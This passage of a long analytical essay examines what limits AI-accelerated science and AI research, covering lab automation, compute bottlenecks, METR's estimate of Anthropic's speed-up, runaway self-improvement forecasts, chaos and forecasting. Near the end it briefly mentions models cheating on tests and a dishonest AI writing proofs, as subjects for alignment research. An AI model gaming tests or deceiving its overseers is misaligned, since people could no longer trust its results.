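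Another common measure counts experiments instead of time. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that compared the software's choice of experiments with another method, usually random selection. In the median result, the software needed a sixth as many experiments to reach the same performance. This saves materials and machine time, but it may not save elapsed time. Suppose that 60 random experiments or ten well-chosen ones would find a good alloy, and each takes a day. A laboratory that could run 60 at once would finish the random ones in a day, while the chosen ones would take ten days if each depended on the last. Many of the comparisons also used tables of old results instead of new experiments. And experienced chemists don't choose at random, so the software's advantage over them is probably less than sixfold.

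Automation does save time when people cause the delay. Machines that run day and night work 168 hours a week instead of 40, about four times as many. They are also getting faster to set up. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) introduces a common way for AI agents to control laboratory instruments, which the company says cuts the time needed to connect them from weeks or months to hours or minutes. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), the physicists Reed, Daly and colleagues had an agent tune an uncalibrated spectrometer until it could measure frequencies to within about one hertz.

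These laboratories still cannot do most experimental science. James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford University, told Hall that they are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. A designer-level AI could help with the engineering, but automating the care of mice would not make them mature any faster.

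### More ideas than tests

Scientists already report that AI is shifting delays towards experiments. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, such as physical experiments or data collection. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

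As Hall notes, the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The answers are also people's impressions, and a backlog can grow for other reasons, such as a cut in funding. Still, Amdahl's law predicts this pattern when only the early stages get faster. If a laboratory can test only ten hypotheses a year, an AI that triples its supply of hypotheses helps only if the laboratory can now choose ten better ones to test.

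Slow experiments would probably hold back some fields much more than others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will speed up first, because computers can check many of their results. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates that AI could about double research output in statistics and computer science with its present abilities, and raise it up to 15 or 16 times if it took over every step that isn't physical. These estimates are presented as scenarios, not forecasts. The study also found that scientists hardly used Claude for physical tasks, so biology and chemistry are further from being automated.

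Scientists expect more from AI than this evidence supports. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report that 98% of the scientists in OpenAI's survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the question was about a hypothetical discovery that would take ten years without AI. The answers measure the 250 respondents' optimism, not how much sooner any discovery arrived.

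### Could biology advance ten times as fast?

Amodei makes a bolder guess, that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, which give biologists new ways to measure or alter living things. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. He guesses that AI could speed up progress this much by making such discoveries at least ten times as often.

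He says that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than long experiments. He adds that many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he says, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

The history of CRISPR supports him only in part. In 1987 Japanese researchers found repeated sequences in the DNA of *E. coli* and did not know what they were for. In 2005 three groups noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which they could see only because other scientists had sequenced many viruses. Experiments on yogurt bacteria confirmed in 2007 that CRISPR was an immune system, and in 2012 researchers showed that they could make it cut DNA at a place they chose. So it took five to seven years to turn a known immune system into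 a tool, and for much of the time before that, biologists lacked the data to recognise it. But a cleverer researcher might have begun investigating the repeats in 1987, and each experiment on bacteria would have taken only days. Some of the delay was also avoidable, since editors at several journals rejected one of the 2005 papers.

Slow experiments do not by themselves rule out a tenfold increase in the rate of discovery. If each discovery takes five years and one arrives every year, about five successful projects are under way at any time. With 50 under way, ten discoveries would arrive every year, even if each still took five years. The AI would need many more laboratories, and the discoveries would have to be independent of one another. Amodei thinks many of them, perhaps most, are independent.

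If ten discoveries each need a year of experiments and each depends on the one before, they will take ten years, however many laboratories there are. This is why Amodei is very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, although he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. A thousand years of human research would surely contain long chains of dependent discoveries as well as many separate ones, so the thousand-year figure seems much less plausible than his main forecast.

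Patients also have to wait longer than researchers do. British regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for two inherited blood disorders, in November 2023, 11 years after the 2012 experiment. The trial for one of them, sickle-cell disease, measured whether patients went at least 12 months without a severe attack of pain. Faster thinking could have shortened much of the 11 years, but the trial would still have had to follow patients for those 12 months.

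Other readers disagree with Amodei in both directions. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen expects slower progress, because he thinks human failings, institutions and laws would hold AI back more than Amodei allows. A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks can't be avoided. The commenter has a point about waits that depend on the method, as genome sequencing shows. A wait is harder to avoid when it is part of the question, as when a doctor asks whether patients will be alive in ten years.

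Amodei's tenfold rate is therefore most believable for tools that biologists can develop in bacteria and cells, where a round of experiments takes days or weeks. It is least believable for ageing. He forecasts that AI could double the human lifespan within those 5 to 10 years, but admits in a footnote that people might not know by then whether it had succeeded.

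## What limits the speed of AI research once AI does the work?

AI experiments run on computers, so researchers can start them at any hour and don't have to breed mice or follow patients. But a large experiment can still take weeks and uses scarce, expensive chips.

### Why ideas need chips

Researchers can rarely show by theory alone that a new way to train a language model will work better. They usually test it by training two models, one with the change and one without, and comparing them. Experiment compute is the computing power used for such tests, as opposed to training or serving the final model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs, and the other 90% for experiments and other training that did not directly produce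 a public model.

Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies bought in large numbers from 2023, does about 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. A large training run of 3 × 10^26 operations would therefore take 100,000 of these chips about 87 days. A test a hundredth of that size would take 1,000 chips the same 87 days, or all 100,000 chips about 21 hours. A company can run slow tests side by side or fast ones one after another, but the total amount of testing depends on its chips.

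Researchers try ideas on small models first so that they use fewer chips, but the results don't always hold for larger models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that much of the measured progress in AI software came from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get larger. A researcher who tried such a change on a small model might see almost no benefit and drop it.

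Software progress also reduces the compute that experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. A researcher can now run 700 times as many experiments on models of GPT-2's quality with the same chips. But companies mostly want to know what will work in their next model, which is usually much larger than the last.

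### Labour to one power, compute to another

Researchers who have no chips cannot discover which of their ideas are good, and chips are no use for research if nobody has an idea to test. A simple model combines the two:

rate of software progress = L^a × E^(1 − a)

Here L is research labour, whether from people or AI, and E is experiment compute. Both start at 1. Software progress means getting the same ability from less training compute. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters. Economists call this formula a Cobb–Douglas function.

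If both inputs double, progress doubles. If a is 0.5 and only labour doubles, progress is multiplied by the square root of two, a rise of about 41%. A hundred times the labour makes progress ten times as fast. Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula puts no ceiling on progress, because enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips.

Nobody has measured *a* directly. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, which makes *a* 0.5. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes 0.55 from a model by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Cunningham and colleagues show that *a* equals labour's share of the research budget if a company spends that budget efficiently. They cite a 2024 estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of a model. That cost includes the final training run,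 so labour's share of the research budget alone is probably higher.

The choice greatly affects how much extra work by researchers we would infer from a given speed-up in progress. If experiment compute stays the same, labour must grow by a factor equal to the speed-up raised to the power 1/a.

| Importance of labour (a) | Extra labour needed to double software progress | Extra labour needed to triple it |
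|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 8 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |

### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence of how much AI has sped up its own development. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

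METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

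METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thought other factors had probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might. So Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace with AI that is still far from able to do its designers' work.

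Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove anything that could speed up other developers. The redactions matter most for judging what will limit progress next. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for the conclusion, which covers only a year.

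Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She used the doubled pace to infer how much AI must be helping each researcher. A company's models improve because its software improves and because it uses more compute to train them. If each accounted for half of the old pace, and training compute grows no faster than before, software progress must have tripled, from half of the old pace to one and a half times it. If software accounted for two thirds of the old pace, software progress must have become 2.5 times as fast.

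Cotra works with a range of 2 to 3 times, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Since she treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, she squares these figures and gets a 4-fold to 9-fold increase in labour. Her final guess is about tenfold, because she also allows for diminishing returns. Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, and a company that goes faster uses up the easy ones sooner, so it needs more and more labour to keep up the new pace.

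Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelvefold, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match for the tenfold figure. Such impressions are weak evidence. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. A tenfold gain would also be a very quick change, since in April 2026 Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI was very unlikely to be giving Anthropic even a fourfold gain.

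### Did the chips do it?

Cotra's inference assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before. Tadepalli doubts this. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more good ideas to test, which makes each chip more valuable. Anthropic would therefore have had a strong incentive to increase its experiment compute in proportion.

If labour and compute rose by the same factor, Greenblatt's exponents imply that labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. Multiplying the 55% by the four fifths that METR attributed to AI puts AI's share at 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is less than half, and says this does not depend on the exact equation. He takes it as a reason to favour regulations that restrict research compute.

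Extra chips would also lower Cotra's estimate. With equal exponents, the labour needed is the square of the software speed-up divided by the growth in experiment compute. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its old trend implied, her range of 4-fold to 9-fold would fall to 2-fold to 4.5-fold.

Tadepalli's argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do, and the company has not published figures that would show whether it did so. Experiment compute can explain a speed-up only if Anthropic's supply of it began to grow faster than before. A company can start using a better model in an afternoon, but it usually orders chips many months ahead. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle whether the supply of experiment compute grew faster, since a company can expand its experiments without expanding its final training runs at the same rate.

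Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. He also credited it with the faster pace of releases, though a company can release models more often by dividing the same progress into smaller steps. His remark is weaker evidence than METR's assessment, because it comes from the company and because AI could be "a major factor" even if extra chips contributed as much.

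### Can thinking replace experiments?

With designer-level AI, labour would be far more plentiful than it is at Anthropic now, and the effect on research speed would depend on how well labour could replace experiment compute. Economists call the measure of this the elasticity of substitution. Suppose compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour. If the elasticity is 2, a company that spends efficiently raises its ratio of labour to compute by 2%. If the elasticity is 0, the ratio stays the same, because each experiment needs a fixed amount of both. The formula with powers has an elasticity of exactly 1.

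The table shows how fast software progresses when labour grows but experiment compute does not, assuming the two start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 330 |

The last three rows differ by less than a factor of three after a tenfold increase in labour, so observing such an increase can't help much in deciding which row is right. They are far apart after a thousandfold increase, which designer-level AI might bring. Even an accurate measurement of the present speed-up would therefore be of little use in predicting the speed-up from a thousandfold increase.

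In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies' hiring and chip use varied with the relative prices of labour and compute. One version of their analysis gave about 2.6, which would make chips a minor obstacle, while another gave roughly zero, which would make them a complete barrier. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

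The high estimate uses all the compute available for research, while the low one adjusts that amount for the size of the leading models, on the assumption that a useful experiment has to grow with the model it is for. If a company gets ten times as many chips and its largest training run also grows tenfold, it can do ten times as many small experiments but only the same number of full-sized ones. Researchers do not know how large an experiment has to be, and the size probably varies with what is being tested. A programmer can check within minutes whether a program uses a chip more efficiently, but a new design for the whole network may need a large test.

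The data are also poor. They come from a few companies over a period when the industry changed completely. The companies paid staff partly in shares that later rose enormously, and obtained some of their chips through partnerships rather than at market prices. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to randomly vary the labour and compute each team gets and measure how much each team achieves. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

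Once AI does the research, it needs chips for thinking as well as for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Running the 20 million artificial researchers estimated by Chan and colleagues would take all of OpenAI's computers, leaving none for testing ideas. If the formula with equal powers holds, it is best to use half the chips for thinking and half for experiments. OpenAI would then have the equivalent of 10 million researchers sharing the half reserved for experiments, so most would wait a long time to run one. Trammell argues that many might also lack separate work to do.

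Disagreement about these limits leads to very different forecasts. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September what it would take for progress to keep accelerating with no more people or chips. By their estimates, a 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For that gain to generate the next 1%, those 0.065 points must make research about 1% more productive, or about 15% per point. They estimated the actual figure at around 9% per point since coding agents arrived, but thought it was rising and might soon be high enough.

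They also describe how AI could cause a spurt of progress that then fades. Suppose AI is good at making programs use chips more efficiently but no better than people at designing the networks. If the programs already use half of what the chips can do, AI can at most double that. After that, progress depends again on network design, where AI adds little. This would seriously limit an AI with uneven skills, but would limit designer-level AI less.

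In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated the feedback between AI progress and AI research with many combinations of plausible values, and progress accelerated without limit in 49% of them. The elasticity of 0.61 he used describes how well one research task can replace another, but his model leaves out any shortage of experiment compute, which would probably lower the 49%.

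### Does AI choose experiments as well as experts?

Researchers with better taste need less compute because they waste fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill in 20 AI models and 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The eight research tasks covered subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. The person or model being tested could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A separate AI wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip and last up to 120 hours in all, with one experiment running at a time.

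Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model got a multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts, who had to design their experiments without help from AI. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

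In the formula with equal powers, making each experiment worth 2.3 ordinary ones has the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.3, which speeds up progress by about 1.5 times. If the multiplier kept doubling every three months, it would grow 16-fold in a year and speed up progress by a further factor of four. In what they call a naive extrapolation, Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, which raised the estimated chance of a runaway acceleration through better taste alone from 51% to 88%.

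Other results give less reason to expect such rapid gains. The quality of the models' final answers, regardless of how much compute they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Models were learning to match an expert's result much sooner, but their ability to surpass it was improving much more slowly. They were also worse than experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest human researchers measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

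Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 official answers from models and found no newly invented component in any of them. Most of the answers tuned a known method or combined several. This is only weak evidence that AI lacks originality, because the human experts' answers contained no inventions either. Forty hours on one chip may be a poor setting for invention.

The researchers also withheld the scoring method on four tasks, since people who design leading models often have to devise their own measure of success. The multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had the scoring method when they did the tasks, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people under the same conditions.

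*TasteVal* offers some direct evidence that thinking can replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it needed about 28% less chip time for the same result. It made more numerical predictions beforehand, read more widely and set conditions for stopping an experiment early. However, the estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with no saving.

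An AI that could predict the result of an experiment would not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results. The best models had closed about half the gap between the error from assuming the last score would repeat and the minimum error set by random variation between identical runs. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030, though an AI able to do its designers' work might do so sooner.

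These predictions concerned small experiments, and the models could learn from similar experiments that had just finished. A program could also score most of the answers in under ten minutes. At a leading company, a researcher may have to decide from a few small tests whether to include a change in a run that will occupy 100,000 chips for three months. The company can stop the run early if it goes badly, but it can't repeat the run for every promising idea.

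## What can no amount of thinking find out?

To separate a lack of information from a lack of time, imagine an AI that could do any amount of thinking instantly but had only the records people have made so far. It would finish the 80 trillion squarings in Rivest's puzzle at once, because the answer follows from numbers he published. It could not name the top card of a shuffled pack that nobody has looked at, or give a patient's blood test result if no sample was ever taken. Two of the five limits on Amodei's list, a lack of data and systems too chaotic to predict, would still hold this AI back. It would also lack a great many facts that only other people know.

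### Theories that fit all the data

Physicists do not know whether the neutrino, a very light particle that passes through almost everything, is its own antiparticle. They have one theory in which it is and another in which it isn't, and both fit every experiment so far. A rare kind of radioactive decay can happen only if the neutrino is its own antiparticle. Experimenters have watched hundreds of kilograms of xenon for years without a confirmed sighting of this decay, but it may still happen very slowly. If half of a sample took 10^28 years to decay in this way, a tonne of the right kind of xenon would produce one such decay about every three years.

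Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows why more thought about the old data cannot settle the matter:

odds of A against B after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

When two theories give the data the same probability, the fraction is one and the odds don't change. Thinking can still change the odds that go into the formula, for example if somebody shows that one theory contradicts itself. It can also find a prediction where the theories differ and that somebody has already tested without realising it.

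The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier faced both situations. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path, which could have meant either an unseen planet or a fault in Newton's law of gravity. Le Verrier calculated where the planet would have to be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. In 1859 he reported that Mercury's orbit was also slightly off and proposed another unseen planet. There was no such planet, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity, his new theory of gravity. The figures for Mercury's orbit had been in print for 56 years, so a much better thinker might have found the theory decades earlier.

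Amodei thinks particle physicists now have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that people badly underestimate how much a better mind could infer from little data. In the story, an unusually clever humanity receives pictures from another universe, encoded in flickering stars at one bit a second. The first picture takes about seven weeks to arrive. Over millennia the humans work out the aliens' physics and psychology and eventually outwit them. The aliens think so slowly that the whole contact seems to them to last three days. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third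 frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

He accepts that there is a limit. One more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so picking one theory out of a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits. A single webcam frame holds millions of bits, though most of them repeat what the neighbouring ones already show. The story itself contains a question that thinking could not settle. After years of work on the first picture, the humans still have two leading theories about what it represents. When a second picture starts to arrive ten years later, its first 128 bits, which take about two minutes to arrive, are enough to choose between them.

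A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the webcam would show the wrong things. Newton's theory says that all masses attract one another, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To measure this kind of attraction in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the AI would have to suppose that something about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple lay out of view. It would be simpler to suppose that the camera was on an accelerating spaceship. titotal illustrates the argument with pictures of an apple and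 some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

titotal and Yudkowsky disagree less than it seems. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would think general relativity fairly likely, but Yudkowsky says only that the AI would be considering it. A sufficiently fast mind could surely write down Einstein's equations, since the mathematics existed before Einstein needed it, but it would have no good reason to rely on them after seeing only three frames. titotal grants that an AI with the same experimental results as human scientists could have found the laws of physics much faster than they did. Designer-level AI would start with all of those results, so what matters is the unknown number of other cases like Mercury's orbit that remain unnoticed in the records.

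### Why better measurements buy so little time

In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, small differences grow exponentially. Let τ be the error-growth time, in which an error becomes e times as large (e is about 2.72). If a forecast starts with an error ε, then after a time t the error is:

ε × e^(t/τ)

The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

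T = τ × ln(Δ/ε)

Suppose a forecaster knows today's temperatures to within 0.1 degrees, a forecast off by ten degrees is useless, and the error-growth time τ is two days. Then Δ/ε is 100, its natural logarithm is 4.6, and the horizon is 9.2 days. Instruments a thousand times as precise would raise the logarithm by ln 1,000, or 6.9, which would extend the horizon by about 14 days, to 23 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another 14 days. To forecast the temperature on a particular day a year ahead, the forecaster would need a starting error about 10^79 times smaller than the error they could tolerate.

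Faster computers do not change ε. Even an instant simulation of the atmosphere would start from the same imprecise measurements.

The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than the formula suggests, because errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could limit how far ahead anyone can forecast, however precise the measurements. Suppose, for example, that measuring features half as large adds four days to the forecast, and that each further halving adds half as many days as the one before. The total gain then never reaches eight days, however many halvings follow. Meteorologists call this limit the butterfly effect, in a stricter sense than the popular one.

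Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather*, tested this with a computer model of the atmosphere. They took 12 real weather situations and reduced the uncertainty about the starting conditions in steps, down to a thousandth of its present level. With τ at two days, the formula predicts that this would extend forecasts by two weeks. They found that even perfect starting data would add only four or five days, and that the first tenfold reduction achieved nearly all of that gain.

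### What AI has changed about the weather

AI weather models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures and need far less computing. According to Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, an earlier estimate held that forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10^30 years of records, but the AI models learned from about 40. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely matched today, whereas a neural network learns general patterns of change and can apply what happened in one region to another.

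But the AI models do not reproduce the butterfly effect. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues made tiny changes to the starting conditions, the forecasts drifted apart much more slowly than in physics-based models. They trace this to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. An AI model can learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems without learning how quickly errors in them spread. Huawei's AI model, Pangu-Weather, comes in versions that advance the weather by 24 hours at a time or by as little as one. In the one-hour version, errors grew more realistically, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2 days instead of 9.3.

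The most striking claim that AI has lengthened the forecast horizon depends on hindsight. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts from 2020 so that Google DeepMind's GraphCast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days. A forecaster could not do this in advance, because the method uses the weather being forecast.

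It is also unclear whether the adjusted conditions were closer to the truth. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21%, on the fourth day. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting conditions alone, adjusted GraphCast itself and got a similar gain. Much of the original 86% may therefore have come from cancelling GraphCast's own errors. GraphCast also lacks the butterfly effect, so its results are weak evidence that the real atmosphere can be predicted for a month.

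### Facts that people hold

Managers at a car company know how many cars it delivered last quarter before the public does, so an outsider can only estimate the number. If a company's board has not decided whether to sell shares, even the board doesn't know the answer. The forecasting site Metaculus included both kinds of question in a tournament in early 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares by mid-March.

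AI forecasters have improved very quickly at such questions. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professionals by 20 points a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer, neither statistically distinguishable from a tie. The bots had no access to Tesla's books, so their gains must have come from finding public information and reasoning about it. Much of what they couldn't predict until recently was therefore predictable without private information.

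The tie may mean that both teams are close to the limit of what public information allows, or it may mean that the bots have caught up and will go on to pull ahead. Contest scores can't show which, because they only rank forecasters against one another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise.

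Market prices are a more demanding comparison, since they combine the knowledge of many traders, some of whom may have private information. ForecastBench, another contest, gives entrants the current price on some questions, so anyone can match the market by copying it. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best AI level with people who have exceptional forecasting records, though the human forecasts dated from 2024. But *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 entrants did worse than the price they were given, and that none beat it by more than luck could explain. The test was strict enough that it could miss a small advantage, and two entrants, one of them an AI, came close to passing it. Still, outsiders seem to have little to gain by thinking harder about a question that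 traders have already priced.

Metaculus also has some direct evidence about the value of extra thinking, because it runs its own bots with identical instructions and the same news service. In the spring tournament, GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 points when set to reason at length and 6.5 on its ordinary setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.9 and 6.2. Both differences suggest a modest gain, but they are within the margin of error. Adding more forecasters did not help. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the top ten did, probably because the weak bots diluted the strong ones. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that bots using more separate sources of research tended to score higher. Builders who add sources may also take more care in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if bots often lacked information.

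### Instruments and questions

An AI could help most with missing measurements. It could work out where two theories differ most and design a detector for that difference, such as a larger tank of xenon with less background noise. Some measurements would still be beyond any known technique. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva is a ring 27 kilometres round. A ring with the same magnets would have to be more than 2,000 light years round to reach the energy at which physicists expect gravity and quantum theory to merge, so an AI would have to find an indirect test.

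Better satellites could add a few days to weather forecasts, but because weather is chaotic, an AI still could not say whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next July. It could predict averages, for example that July there will be warmer than January. Better instruments also could not predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, because according to standard quantum theory nothing determines the moment in advance.

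We can learn a fact about the past only if some trace of it survives. Researchers have used X-ray scans and machine learning to read parts of scrolls that Vesuvius charred in the year 79 and that nobody could unroll. An AI might recover many more texts this way, but it could not recover a text whose only copy burned to ash that has since scattered.

An AI can often learn what people want or know by asking them, which is usually easier and more reliable than inferring it, so an aligned AI would have good reason to ask. Asking is harder when people gain by hiding the truth, though the right rules can reduce their incentive to lie. For example, in a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, nobody gains by misstating what the item is worth to them. But an AI cannot learn someone's decision by asking before they have made it. A woman who is still considering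 a job offer can tell the AI which way she is leaning, but she may change her mind if the AI then announces that she will accept.

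## Can work whose results are hard to check be handed over?

When an AI produces an answer, people have to decide whether to rely on it. A task is hard to check if people cannot reliably judge its result, even with the result in front of them. Someone who could never solve a difficult sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. A plan for winning an election is much harder to check, because the party learns months later whether it won, and even then nobody can be sure the plan made the difference.

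### Why proofs and programs go first

Formal proofs and many programs are easy to test. Developers can train an AI by rewarding answers that pass, and users can generate a thousand answers and keep one that works. Nobody has to trust the author, because a proof that passes is valid even if a dishonest AI wrote it.

Generating many answers helps much less when the test for choosing among them is poor. Suppose that one answer in a hundred is right, and that a reviewer accepts all the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the reviewer accepts 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted answers are wrong. Generating a million answers would not change that percentage. But if the reviewer accepted only one in a million of the wrong answers, almost all the accepted answers would be right.

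Even a good test may cover only part of what people want. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but somebody has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. A program can pass all its tests and still be hard to maintain.

### Judging by numbers, by experiment and by argument

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Alignment research would matter even to people who already had an aligned AI, because that AI might design a more capable successor, and they would need to know whether the successor was aligned too.

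Carlsmith calls research "number go up" when people judge it mainly by whether a measurement improved, such as how accurately a model predicts internet text. Much research on making AI more capable is like this, and so is some alignment research, such as reducing how often a model cheats on a test.

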